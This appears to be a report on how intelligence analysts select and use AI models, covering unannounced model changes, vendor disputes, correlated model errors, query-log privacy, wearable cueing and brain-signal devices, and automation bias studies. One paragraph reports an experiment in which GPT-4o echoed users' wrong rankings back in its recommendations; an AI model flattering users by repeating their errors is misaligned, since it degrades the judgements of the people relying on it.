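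Changes to the software around a model can also make an assistant worse. From early March 2026, users complained that Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the assistant faster. A bug then made the assistant repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Finally, engineers added an instruction to keep answers short. They had tested it for several weeks without seeing a problem, but one test in a broader set they ran later showed a 3 percent drop. The last fix came on 20 April. Anthropic could inspect every part of the system and still found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation at first, so a customer would probably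 have found it harder.

Hosted models sometimes change without any announcement. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sent tiny requests every hour to 189 hosted models and recorded the probabilities they gave to possible next words. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests that something has changed. The study detected 37 likely changes in just over four months, 34 of them in open-weight models, which customers might have expected to stay the same. Checking one model every hour costs about 14 cents a year, but the checks don't show whether its answers have become better or worse.

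A model's name does not reliably show which version is running. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine providers they examined offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently points to. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. None of the nine providers lets outsiders verify that the model being served is the one in the published safety tests.

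An agency can pin a dated version, which means requesting that version by name every time. But providers eventually retire old versions, so pinning mostly gives the agency time to test the next one.

### Rerunning a fixed test set

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes treating a new model like any other piece of software that a system depends on. The customer tests it first, and an automatic gate blocks it if it falls below a set standard. *RADE* (2026) recommends using two sets of cases at every update, one that stays the same so that results are comparable, and one that is new each time so that the system also meets unfamiliar material. It also offers a simple measure of change,

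D = Pr[ *g*_old(*x*) ≠ *g*_new(*x*) ],

where *g* is the type of outcome for request *x*, such as answering, declining to answer or passing the case to a person. D is the share of requests for which that outcome changes. A high value is not necessarily bad, since the new version may be right to decline more often. D also misses any case in which both versions answer but give different answers, so the agency has to score correctness separately.

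Imagine an agency with 200 known-answer cases, which are past or constructed cases whose correct answer is established.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 148 | 12 |
| **Old version wrong** | 22 | 18 |

Accuracy has risen from 80 to 85 percent, with 22 errors corrected and 12 new ones introduced. The new errors are the most useful results for analysts, and somebody should read them all. If nine involve translated shipping notices, the manager can warn everyone who uses the assistant for shipping, or keep the old version for that work. The improvement could be due to chance. If the update made no real difference, 34 changed results would still split at least as unevenly as 22 to 12 about one time in eight.

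Some answers will change even without an update, because a language model may answer the same question differently on different runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which the same version gave different answers on repeated runs 2.8 or 7.0 percent of the time. At those rates, about 6 to 14 of the 200 answers would change by chance. The agency should run the old version twice before comparing it with the new one.

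To do all this, an agency needs permission to test the new version and control over when it goes live, and neither is automatic. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking in their terms, either explicitly or through broad clauses about competing products. An agency would be wise to get both rights in writing.

### Losing access to the assistant

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model available on the US military's classified systems, where it ran through a partnership with the software company Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth determined on 3 March that using Claude was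 a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to a later court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Defense One reported that President Trump also ordered all federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools.

The courts disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a judge in California called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington, ruling on a designation made under a different rule, let the Pentagon continue removing Claude. The majority opinion said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can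 label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Other agencies had begun testing Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, by May (Axios, 2026, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*). For most of the year, an analyst's access to Anthropic's models therefore depended on her agency and the latest court ruling.

Accounts differ on how hard it is to switch AI models. A source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that swapping models was simple. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, said he could not easily turn on other models, because connecting one to classified systems takes a lot of work (Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026)). Both can be right, since installing a model is quick only after it has passed security review and engineers have connected it to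 the other software.

People take longer to adjust. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that she worried about a slightly higher risk of automation bias early in the transition. As with negative flips, but on a larger scale, staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made different ones.

Michael said the department would never again rely on one model, and by May it had agreements with eight AI developers. Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April that the agency also wanted several vendors, and warned against letting "the whims of a single company" limit how it uses AI, according to Defense One.

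Having several vendors protects an agency from a dispute with one of them, but not from the failure of something they all depend on. In November 2026 the NSA's internal classified network was down for days, and officials said a cyberattack was not the cause, according to *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted by The Straits Times. An assistant on such a network is unreachable during an outage, however many models it offers. If two assistants are each down 1 percent of the time, or about three and a half days a year, and they fail independently, both will be down together for less than an hour a year. If every failure comes from a network they share, both will be down together for the full three and a half days.

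A manager therefore needs a second model that has already passed review and scored acceptably on the known-answer cases, preferably one that runs on separate servers. Each additional model costs money to connect and test, and analysts have to learn its weaknesses. The team also needs a written procedure for working without an assistant, because an analyst with a deadline can't wait for a court ruling or a network repair.

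### The same error on many desks

If ten analysts ask one model about a missile's range, a misreading in its answer can end up in ten drafts. A supervisor may take their agreement as strong confirmation, when it is no better than agreement among three newspapers relying on the same unnamed official. Using models from different companies helps less than expected, because they make surprisingly similar mistakes.

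*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. For human forecasters' errors, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the models' training data barely changed the models' average.

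If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and their errors average out to zero over many questions, averaging their forecasts leaves this fraction of one forecaster's squared error:

(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*,

where *r* is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors.

| Forecasters averaged | Unrelated errors (*r* = 0) | Typical people (*r* = 0.2) | The three models (*r* = 0.77) |
|---|---|---|---|
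| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 85% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 79% |
| No limit | 0% | 20% | 77% |

Three people therefore remove about half of the squared error, while three models remove only 15 percent. With models this correlated, even an unlimited number would reduce the error only as much as about 1.3 independent models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They did so substantially more often when they were individually more accurate, or when they shared a developer or base architecture. An agency that buys the two best models available may therefore get two that make many of the same errors.

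Voting can also lower accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on questions about the Colombian legal system. A majority vote was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but some of those answers must be lucky guesses, since 15 models were answering multiple-choice questions. Weak models outvoting strong ones may also explain part of the vote's shortfall. A panel of three good models would be a fairer test of voting, though the forecasting result suggests the gain would be modest.

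A second model is more useful for flagging answers to check than for voting on which answer is right. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10 of 100 questions, and both are wrong on 6 of them. If they give the same wrong answer on 5 of those 6, they disagree on 9 questions in total. An analyst who checks those 9 will find half of the first model's errors, whereas 9 questions picked at random would contain about one. Comparing the models won't reveal the other five errors, because both give the same answer. To find those, the analyst needs evidence that neither model has used, or a colleague who works from the original documents without an assistant.

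### What the logs record, and who can read them

Shared errors are easier to correct in the cloud, as long as someone keeps a log. If an analyst discovers that the assistant misdated a shipping notice, a supervisor can search for every colleague who received the same answer and every draft that included it. Supervisors can also use logs to see if nobody ever rejects the assistant's suggestions, or if one team has stopped using it. Logs can later serve as proof of who decided what if they record the question, the answer, the model version and the passages the model read.

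The same log lets a manager see an analyst's half-formed hypotheses, her basic questions about things she is supposed to know, and the hours she worked. If she expects her supervisor to read it, she may stop asking the assistant to argue against the official view, which is one of its better uses. An agency can reduce that risk by letting supervisors see team totals, requiring a stated reason to open one person's record, and logging who opens it. These rules won't help much unless analysts know about them and trust that they are followed.

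Outsiders also want the logs. On 24 November 2026, news outlets reported that hackers had broken into an unclassified system used to study open-source material by analysts at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites one person familiar with the breach who confirmed it and a second who said that the disruption was over and had not affected classified systems. The Straits Times reported that the breach had also affected NGA, the satellite imagery agency. The hackers were thought to have used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer had released earlier in the year. Investigators did not know who was responsible, although two people said early signs pointed to China.

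It was not clear what the hackers had taken, and there is no public evidence that they obtained any record of analysts' searches, but the possibility is serious. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) quotes Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress as saying that anyone who can see what analysts search for and which topics they follow gets "a solid look at U.S. intelligence priorities and blind spots". The pattern of searches may be secret even if every document in the system is public. If the neighbouring state learned that foreign analysts had suddenly begun asking about sea closures off its range, it could move the test or stage a distraction.

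Bernstein also noted that these systems are hard to secure because they have to stay open to the public internet. An agency can limit the damage from a breach by storing names separately from the text of queries and by deleting routine queries after a set period. However, the agency can't then use the deleted queries to trace an error or show how an analyst reached a judgement.

### Running the model on a local machine

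The alternative is to run a model on the analyst's own computer. This requires an open-weight model, and many of the strongest commercial models are not open-weight. The model also has to fit on the machine. Engineers often shrink models by storing their weights with less numerical precision, which can change their answers, so the agency has to test the shrunken version rather than rely on published scores for the original.

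| | Commercial cloud | Isolated classified cloud | Analyst's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides when the model changes | Largely the provider | The agency, if its contract says so | Whoever maintains the machine |
| What can cut off access | A dispute, an outage or a lost connection | A network failure or an order to remove the model | Mainly a broken machine or an order to remove the model |
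| Who can read the queries | The agency and, depending on the contract, the provider | The agency | Whoever has the machine |
| Which models are available | The widest choice | Those that have passed security review | Open-weight models small enough to fit |

A local model stays the same until someone replaces it, and it works without a connection. The analyst's questions need never leave her machine, so an intruder would have to break into many computers to learn what a whole agency is studying. But the agency loses the central record, so if the model turns out to misread a certain kind of notice, nobody can look up who received the bad answer. Technicians also have to correct every machine separately. Some machines will miss the correction, and two analysts may then get different answers without knowing why. A stolen laptop may also carry months of queries.

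Open weights alone do not provide stability. Most of the unannounced changes in the 2025 monitoring study affected open-weight models run by commercial hosts, so stability depends on who controls the installation. Local delivery also does not stop errors from spreading, because copies of a model on a hundred laptops have the same weaknesses as one copy on a server.

An agency can use a cloud model for most work and keep a smaller local one for outages and for questions that would reveal too much if they leaked. It needs to test the local model separately on the known-answer cases, because analysts will use that model when they have the least time to check its work.

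## Choosing wearable assistants: what glasses, earpieces and brain sensors do to attention

A few assistants run on equipment that the analyst wears. Smart glasses and headsets overlay marks on whatever she is looking at, a technique called augmented reality. Earpieces and similar devices speak to her. Sensors measure her brain activity, eye movements or fatigue so that software can respond.

### Where analysts can wear them

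US intelligence analysts handle their most secret material in rooms called sensitive compartmented information facilities. Agencies commonly ban personal electronics there because a microphone, camera or radio link could carry secrets out, and smart glasses usually have all three. The analyst working on the missile question therefore can't wear ordinary smart glasses while she reads intercepts. An agency can make exceptions for equipment it owns and has inspected, but it would still have to connect the device securely to a classified network.

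Other analysts have more freedom. A fact-checker could wear an earpiece at a campaign rally, and an investment analyst could wear glasses on a factory tour. But there is little public evidence that analysts in any field routinely wear an assistant. Most of the experiments on overlaid cues tested soldiers, students or paid online participants. Only the research on brain sensors tested professional imagery analysts.

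### What a cue shows and what it hides

A cue is a mark, such as an arrow or an outline, that directs the wearer's eye to a target. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, explains its benefit with a standard model of visual search. Someone looking for a target among *N* other objects checks them one at a time and, on average, finds the target about halfway through. The search takes

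*a* + *tN*/2

seconds, where *t* is the time needed to check one object and *a* is the time needed to respond. A perfect cue leads straight to the target, so the time falls to *a* + *t*. With 18 other objects, half a second to check each and one second to respond, the cue cuts the search from 5.5 seconds to 1.5.

The same model suggests that a cue can make the wearer miss something important. Suppose one of the 18 other objects is urgent, but nobody asked her to look for it. Without a cue, she has an even chance of checking it before she reaches her target, but with one she goes straight to the target and will probably never check the urgent object. Real vision is less orderly, since a striking object can catch the eye on its own, but experiments have found this kind of loss, which psychologists call attentional tunnelling.

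Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens demonstrated the effect in *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001). Sixteen military personnel piloted a simulated unmanned aircraft while searching for camouflaged targets. Cues marked some of the targets and were correct either 100 or 75 percent of the time. The cues helped participants find the targets they expected but drew attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were weaker when the cues were 75 percent reliable. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (1998), Yeh, Wickens and Seagull had already observed tunnelling with helmet displays, where cues to ordinary targets drew attention away from an unexpected nuclear device.

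Designers face a tradeoff when they make cues more reliable, because a more accurate assistant can make its wearer more likely to miss things it was not built to find. Someone who can't fully trust a cue has a reason to keep looking around and may notice other things, but a more reliable cue removes that reason.

The 2001 experiment also varied how realistic the terrain looked. Greater realism made people rely more on the cues when the cues were reliable. But *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000), a conference paper with a very similar design, found that realism had no direct effect on trust in the display. People may rely more on a realistic display without trusting it more, but sixteen participants are too few to establish this.

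Newer headsets have similar benefits and drawbacks. *Enhancing Visual Search in Large Naturalistic Environments with Augmented Reality Cueing*, a 2025 conference paper, analysed data from 35 people from a university engineering college who wore Microsoft's HoloLens 2. They searched a scene 157 degrees wide through a display that covered only 43 degrees. A single correct cue cut the average search by about four seconds and the error rate by about 19 percentage points. Pairing a cue for the general direction with one for the exact spot worked even better. Across correct and incorrect cues, the error rate fell from 7.4 percent with one cue to 5.0 percent with two.

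In half of the trials, the cues pointed to an empty spot 17 percent of the time. People made more errors when that happened, and having two cues did not protect them. Both cues were always wrong in the same way, so people could not catch the error by comparing them.

A better cue can also discourage checking. In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) had 56 people search using several kinds of headset cue. The cue that helped most when it was right was also the one people most often followed without checking when it was wrong.

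Warden ran similar searches on a desktop monitor, in an augmented-reality headset and in virtual reality, and people followed wrong cues on all three, so the headset itself is not the main cause of tunnelling. There was also a trend towards missing urgent targets that had no cue. A manager who decides against glasses still has to consider tunnelling, because a box drawn around a launcher on an ordinary screen is also a cue.

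Designers can choose whether a cueing system is more likely to miss targets or to mark things that aren't targets. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in a series of computer-generated landscapes. For some participants the software left tanks unmarked, and for others it put tank icons over houses. False marks hurt performance more than missing ones, and errors hurt it more when the objects were far away. Participants' ratings of trust and workload changed less than their performance did, so they may not have noticed how much the errors affected them.

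This result seems to favour an assistant that marks only what it is sure of, but such an assistant is safer for a wearer who still searches the whole scene than for one who has stopped. The participants had good reason to keep searching, because they knew they were looking for tanks and that the software might miss some. In Yeh and Wickens's experiments, the objects people missed were ones they did not expect.

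### Assistants that speak

A spoken assistant leaves the wearer's eyes free but competes for her attention with whoever is talking to her. In *Wearable Reasoner*, Danry and colleagues (2020) tested a device that classifies spoken arguments by whether they come with supporting evidence. Participants heard arguments on socially divisive issues and rated how far they agreed with each one, how reasonable it was, and how willing they would be to donate to an organisation that backed it.

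The experiment compared two kinds of feedback. One told participants only whether a claim was supported or unsupported. The other explained the verdict by giving a sample of the supporting evidence, according to *Trust Me, I'm an AI*, an article on the technology site Hackster. The article puts the classifier's average accuracy at 90.5 percent. When given explanations, participants found claims that came with evidence more reasonable than bare claims, and agreed with them more. In interviews, they also said they were happy to have a second opinion, according to the project's MIT Media Lab web page, *Wearable Reasoner*.

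The lab describes this as an improvement in rationality, but it could also make an analyst easier to deceive. The device detects whether a speaker offers evidence, not whether the evidence is true, and competent deceivers offer plenty of it. For example, the neighbouring state could publish an exercise schedule to pass off its missile test as an exercise. An assistant that makes the analyst more inclined to agree with supported claims would then help the deception. Two members of the project, Danry and Maes (2026), have since written in *Augmenting Intuition* that prompts to reflect are effective but take effort and interrupt people's work.

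Other developers want a wearable to supply facts. Soldiers and emergency workers often contact distant experts for advice, which the military calls reach-back support. Jenkins, Leather and colleagues built a prototype, KNOWSIGHT, to stand in for those experts when the connection fails (*Generative AI Wearable Assistant for Simulated Reach-Back Support*, 2023). The wearer asks a question aloud. A camera worn on a ring identifies objects in view, a language model draws on stored documents, and the device reads out an answer.

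The team tried KNOWSIGHT on geopolitics, radio communications and the repair of an air base after an attack. Seven people without expertise in these subjects rated its answers, and average accuracy scores ranged from 3.6 to 3.9 out of 5. The raters often disagreed, and as non-experts they were not well qualified to judge accuracy. No technician used the device on a real job.

KNOWSIGHT answered short factual questions best. The repair manuals define only small and large craters, but when testers asked what counts as a medium crater, it frequently gave a diameter of 1 to 10 kilometres, probably because of geology in its training data. A soldier standing on a damaged runway would know that was wrong, but he might not notice a runway width that was off by twenty feet, especially if he heard it only once.

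KNOWSIGHT also shows that little of a wearable assistant may be worn on the body. The battery lasted four to five hours, but the language models needed at least 32 gigabytes of graphics memory, so they ran on a nearby laptop. Models of similar quality have since become smaller, but designers still have to choose between a modest model on the device, which drains the battery, and a stronger one elsewhere, which adds delay and needs a connection.

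Jenkins and colleagues did not measure the delay or its effect on users. A two-second wait is probably harmless when the user asks a question about a manual, but a much shorter delay can put an overlaid cue in the wrong place. If the wearer is turning her head at 100 degrees a second and a cue appears a tenth of a second late, it will be 10 degrees out of place, almost a quarter of the width of the HoloLens display, unless the headset corrects for the movement.

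### Using brain signals to sort satellite images

In 2005 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, started a programme called Neurotechnology for Intelligence Analysts. Computers were then poor at finding objects in satellite pictures. People could recognise an aircraft at a glance, but they spent a long time scrolling and zooming to reach it. The programme aimed to use this quick recognition without the scrolling and zooming.

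*Phase I Analysis Report for UCSD/SoCal NIA Team* (Makeig, 2007) describes a system that used an analyst's brain activity to help find targets in satellite images. Software cut a large image into about 16,800 small clips and showed them to the analyst in bursts of 49, at 12 clips a second, while a cap of electrodes recorded the electrical activity of her brain (electroencephalography, or EEG). When people spot something they are looking for, their brains respond in a characteristic way. The best-known part of this response is the P300, a wave that appears about 300 milliseconds after the picture. By then three more clips had gone past, so the software had to use the timing to match each response to the right clip.

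After every burst, the analyst pressed a button to report no targets, one target, or more than one. The software combined her report with the EEG to estimate the probability that each clip held a target. It then coloured a map of the area by probability, and she could zoom in on the promising parts.

The software first had to learn each analyst's responses from a practice session with known targets. The system still worked when two analysts practised on aircraft and then searched for helipads, which suggests that it was detecting recognition in general rather than a response to one shape. Three NGA analysts took part in the main test.

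| Analyst | Targets caught with EEG | Clips wrongly flagged | Time | Targets found by ordinary search | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 of 106 | 5,149 | 42 min | 36 of 113 | 36 min |
| 2 | 103 of 114 | 1,859 | 37 min | 37 of 113 | 14 min |
| 3 | 100 of 114 | 2,153 | 45 min | 11 of 113 | 51 min |

The analysts caught 89 percent of the targets with the EEG system and 25 percent by ordinary search. However, they hurried through the ordinary search, possibly because of how Makeig's team instructed them, so the real advantage was probably smaller. The times for the EEG system also leave out the time needed to check the clips it flagged. On average it flagged about 3,150 clips, and only one in 32 held a target. Checking each for one second would take another 53 minutes.

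It is also hard to tell how much the brain signals contributed. Whenever an analyst reported no targets in a burst, the software set the probability for all 49 clips to zero, so the button alone ruled out much of the image. Only 45 of roughly 340 bursts contained targets, so an analyst who identified those bursts perfectly would have narrowed the search to about 2,200 clips without wearing a cap.

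The EEG was supposed to pick out the clips that contained a target within a burst, but it did this only modestly well. In bursts that contained a target and that the analyst had reported correctly, the software ranked a clip with a target above a clip without one about 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Makeig thinks the main reasons were that some helipads were faint or only partly visible, and that many appeared close together.

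Seffers writes in *Brainwaves Boost Intelligence* that the brain's signal comes before the analyst consciously realises that she has seen something interesting. Makeig's team searched its pilot data for cases where the cap picked up a target the analyst had overlooked, but could not detect them with confidence. The software therefore relied on the button when an analyst reported nothing.

In the programme's second phase, 12 Defense Department analysts searched areas of 225 to 300 square kilometres for missile sites and helipads. Seffers reports that programme documents claimed an improvement of at least 600 percent without explaining what had improved. The programme's manager, Todd Hughes, more cautiously expected analysts to cover ground at least twice as fast, and said the precise gain would not be known until the final tests. Three competing prototypes then went to an NGA testbed, and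 the agency was to decide which, if any, to adopt.

No public record seems to show that NGA adopted any of them. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that the agency's analysts increasingly rely on AI software for the detection work that the caps were meant to speed up. A brain-signal system would now have to beat that software or find targets that it misses. The old comparisons with manual search can't show whether it would.

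University research continues under easier conditions. *Integrating Language-Image Prior into EEG Decoding for Cross-Task Zero-Calibration RSVP-BCI* (2025) describes an attempt to remove the practice session, using satellite and other images shown at 10 a second. About 4 percent of the images held targets, compared with under 1 percent in Makeig's test. Most existing datasets use large targets, according to *Spatio-Temporal Progressive Attention Model for EEG Classification in Rapid Serial Visual Presentation* (2025). Stoica, Matran-Fernandez and colleagues found that pooling signals from several people worked better than using one person's, but an agency would need several analysts to look at the same pictures.

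NGA has since funded sensors for a different purpose, which is to measure how AI tools affect imagery analysts. In 2023 it chose HRL Laboratories, a research company owned by Boeing and General Motors, to do this. HRL Laboratories' *HRL to Make SENSE of Analyst Neuro-Ergonomics* (2023) explains that a tool could raise an analyst's output at first but overload her over time. The planned system would track accuracy, speed and fatigue together. This may be a better use of sensors, because a log of finished work would show overload only late. But it would also give an employer data on each analyst's mental state, which is more intimate than anything in a query log.

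### Compared with a desktop

On a desktop, the analyst can put an answer beside the document it came from. Glasses have much less room, and a long passage would cover the scene she is trying to watch. With speech, there is no text to look back at, and an assistant talking at a normal rate needs about a minute to read out 150 words. An evidence-only display, which shows sources without a verdict, would be hard to fit on most wearables.

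Advice from a wearable also tends to arrive while its user is doing something else, whereas a desktop assistant can usually wait until the user turns to it. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026) lists the timing of interruptions as an unsolved problem, because the software must infer what the wearer needs from her gaze, behaviour and surroundings. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) discusses Satori, an experimental assistant that gives step-by-step guidance. If the wearer does something outside the camera's view, the guidance may no longer match what she is doing. Frequently asking her for confirmation does not solve the problem, because the requests interrupt the task.

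Cameras and microphones also record people who may not have agreed to it, such as a source the wearer is interviewing or a colleague whose screen is in view. Some US states require everyone in a private conversation to consent before anyone records it. Even where recording is legal, people may say less to someone wearing a camera, and an analyst who depends on what they tell her could lose more than she gains from the assistant.

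### When a wearable is worth choosing

The experiments reasonably support one use, which is overlaying cues for someone searching a wide scene for a known kind of object. The cues save time and reduce errors if they are usually right. This evidence comes from soldiers and students in simulated scenes, and it also shows that somebody else should watch for anything unexpected. Brain-signal triage has been tested on real analysts, but those tests are too old, and the comparisons too loose, to justify buying it today.

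The remaining conditions are inferences. A wearable probably makes sense when the analyst is away from her desk, her hands or eyes are busy, and her questions have short answers that she can check on the spot. A security analyst tracing a cable in a server room, for example, might ask which machine uses a given port, then read the label. Mistakes should be easy to undo, the setting should allow recording, and the device should stay quiet unless she asks it something. The missile question meets almost none of these conditions, because she has to compare long documents in a room where she probably can't wear the device. Even an analyst whose workplace allows glasses would do better to make that sort of judgement at a desk.

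## How advice changes an analyst's judgement, and what training does about it

An assistant can change an analyst's judgement before it recommends anything. Suppose the analyst working on the missile question begins by asking for hypotheses and an outline, and the assistant suggests a test, an exercise or maintenance. She may weigh the evidence for those three carefully but never consider a fourth possibility, that the neighbour is staging the activity for foreign satellites to see. Counting how often she follows or rejects advice would not reveal this influence.

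### Who sets the question

In June 2026 a professor at the US National Intelligence University argued in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, that generative AI differs from earlier tools. New sensors and faster computers changed what went into analysis, she writes, but people still did the reasoning. A language model also helps to frame the problem and develop the options, as a colleague would, and it can do so at every draft. She expects this to pull analysts towards mainstream interpretations. She also worries that junior analysts will have fewer of the exchanges with mentors that teach them to judge evidence.

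She makes five recommendations. Analysts should disclose which parts of a product came from AI and which prompts they used. Services should insist on established methods for dissent, such as devil's advocacy and alternative analysis. They should combine several AI models with human judgement, train analysts in AI's limitations, and set up audits that examine how AI contributed to mistaken assessments. Her essay is an argument and contains no measurements. Using several models may help less than she hopes, since models from different companies tend to make the same errors.

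Experiments have tested parts of her case. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that clinicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view. Psychologists call this anchoring, the pull of a first estimate on later ones. It is the main reason for a commit-first procedure, in which the analyst records her judgement before she sees the assistant's. But the clinicians were reacting to a proposed answer, which comes later than the choice of hypotheses.

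The closest evidence on how assistants affect analysts' hypotheses comes from experiments on inventing things. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compared a language model that asked people questions with one that produced ideas for them. People who were asked questions ended up with more varied ideas than people who were given ideas, and more varied ideas than they had before the conversation. A third version, which offered suggestions, narrowed people's ideas in the first experiment but not in a second one about new products. Whether an assistant narrows people's ideas therefore seems to depend on the task and on how the assistant takes part.

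*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) also compared product ideas. Having people choose the problem and an AI propose the solution produced the second most varied set of ideas of all the strategies tested. Asking an AI for one idea in each of many separate sessions sharply reduced variety, so an analyst who puts the missile question to ten new chats should not expect ten independent lists of hypotheses. Product ideas are an imperfect comparison, because a varied list of hypotheses is no use if the true one is missing.

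Analysts can also influence the assistant. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 adults with little chatbot experience to rank items by their importance for survival in imaginary emergencies. Each person made a ranking alone, discussed it with GPT-4o and then made a final one. Each additional item that a person wrongly included at the start went with about 0.25 more wrong items in the assistant's recommendations. People's final rankings were also worse when the assistant repeated more of their mistakes. The experiment did not vary the first rankings at random, so people and the model may have made some of the same mistakes independently. Still, an analyst who wants a second opinion would be wise to leave her own out of the prompt.

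### Identifying friendly and enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report a larger experiment on what people do once they have a verdict. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They first practised on five aircraft, with no time limit, and learned after each whether they were right.

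Participants then completed ten timed rounds, five easier and five harder. They had ten or seven seconds to answer, and in the harder rounds one of the features was completely hidden. In eight of the nine conditions, they then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could keep or change their answer. A label described the adviser as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still going through it. In the ninth condition, participants received no advice and could not revise their answers.

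The experiment assigned right and wrong advice at random, so advisers were right about half the time whatever their label. Participants could not discover this because they received no feedback after the practice rounds.

People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the probability of changing was 19 percent for people least familiar with AI, peaked at 29 percent for those with moderate familiarity and fell to 22 percent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. But these figures include changes from wrong to right, so the people most likely to change did not necessarily have the worst judgement. People with different levels of familiarity may also differ in other ways.

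Skill at the task also affected how often people changed their answers on an AI's advice. Those who got every practice aircraft right later did so 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. Describing the AI as extensively tested rather than still in testing had a smaller effect, with people changing their answers only about two percentage points more often.

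In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias by counting how often people gave up a right answer because an AI gave a wrong one. They used only the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture.

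Cadets made this mistake less often, but the size of the difference depends on which trials go into the calculation.

| Trials counted | Cadets who switched to the wrong answer | Public who switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Only rounds in which the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
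| Only rounds in which the AI was wrong and the person had started right (rough estimate) | About 10% | About 35% |

The first pair of figures includes rounds in which the AI was right, so nobody could have followed wrong advice. Removing those rounds roughly halves the number of rounds and so roughly doubles the percentages. The second pair comes from a statistical model and also accounts for age, sex, practice scores, and people's background in AI and beliefs about it.

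Even the second pair understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because some people had already chosen the wrong answer and had no right answer to give up. The third pair is an estimate that excludes these people. It assumes that the AI was wrong in exactly half of the rounds and that people's first answers were as accurate as during practice, when cadets scored 77 percent and the public 52 percent. Time pressure makes the second assumption doubtful, so the figures are only approximate, but the exclusion probably increases the cadets' advantage.

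### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training is responsible. Cadets study military decision-making and learn to work with AI, and those in the experiment knew considerably more about AI than the public did. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove this, because people were not randomly assigned to West Point and the two groups differed in several other ways.

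The most important difference is probably skill at identifying aircraft. The public scored 52 percent in practice, which is barely better than guessing when there are only two possible answers. Someone who is guessing can sensibly accept advice from an adviser described as extensively tested, yet the experiment counts this as automation bias whenever the advice is wrong. A cadet who can recognise the wing tips has a better reason to reject the advice.

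The statistical model did adjust for practice scores, which had no significant effect. But the scores were based on only five aircraft, so they are a crude measure of skill. Skill could also have two opposing effects, because skilled people more often have a right answer to give up but are less willing to give it up. If these effects cancelled out, practice scores would appear not to matter.

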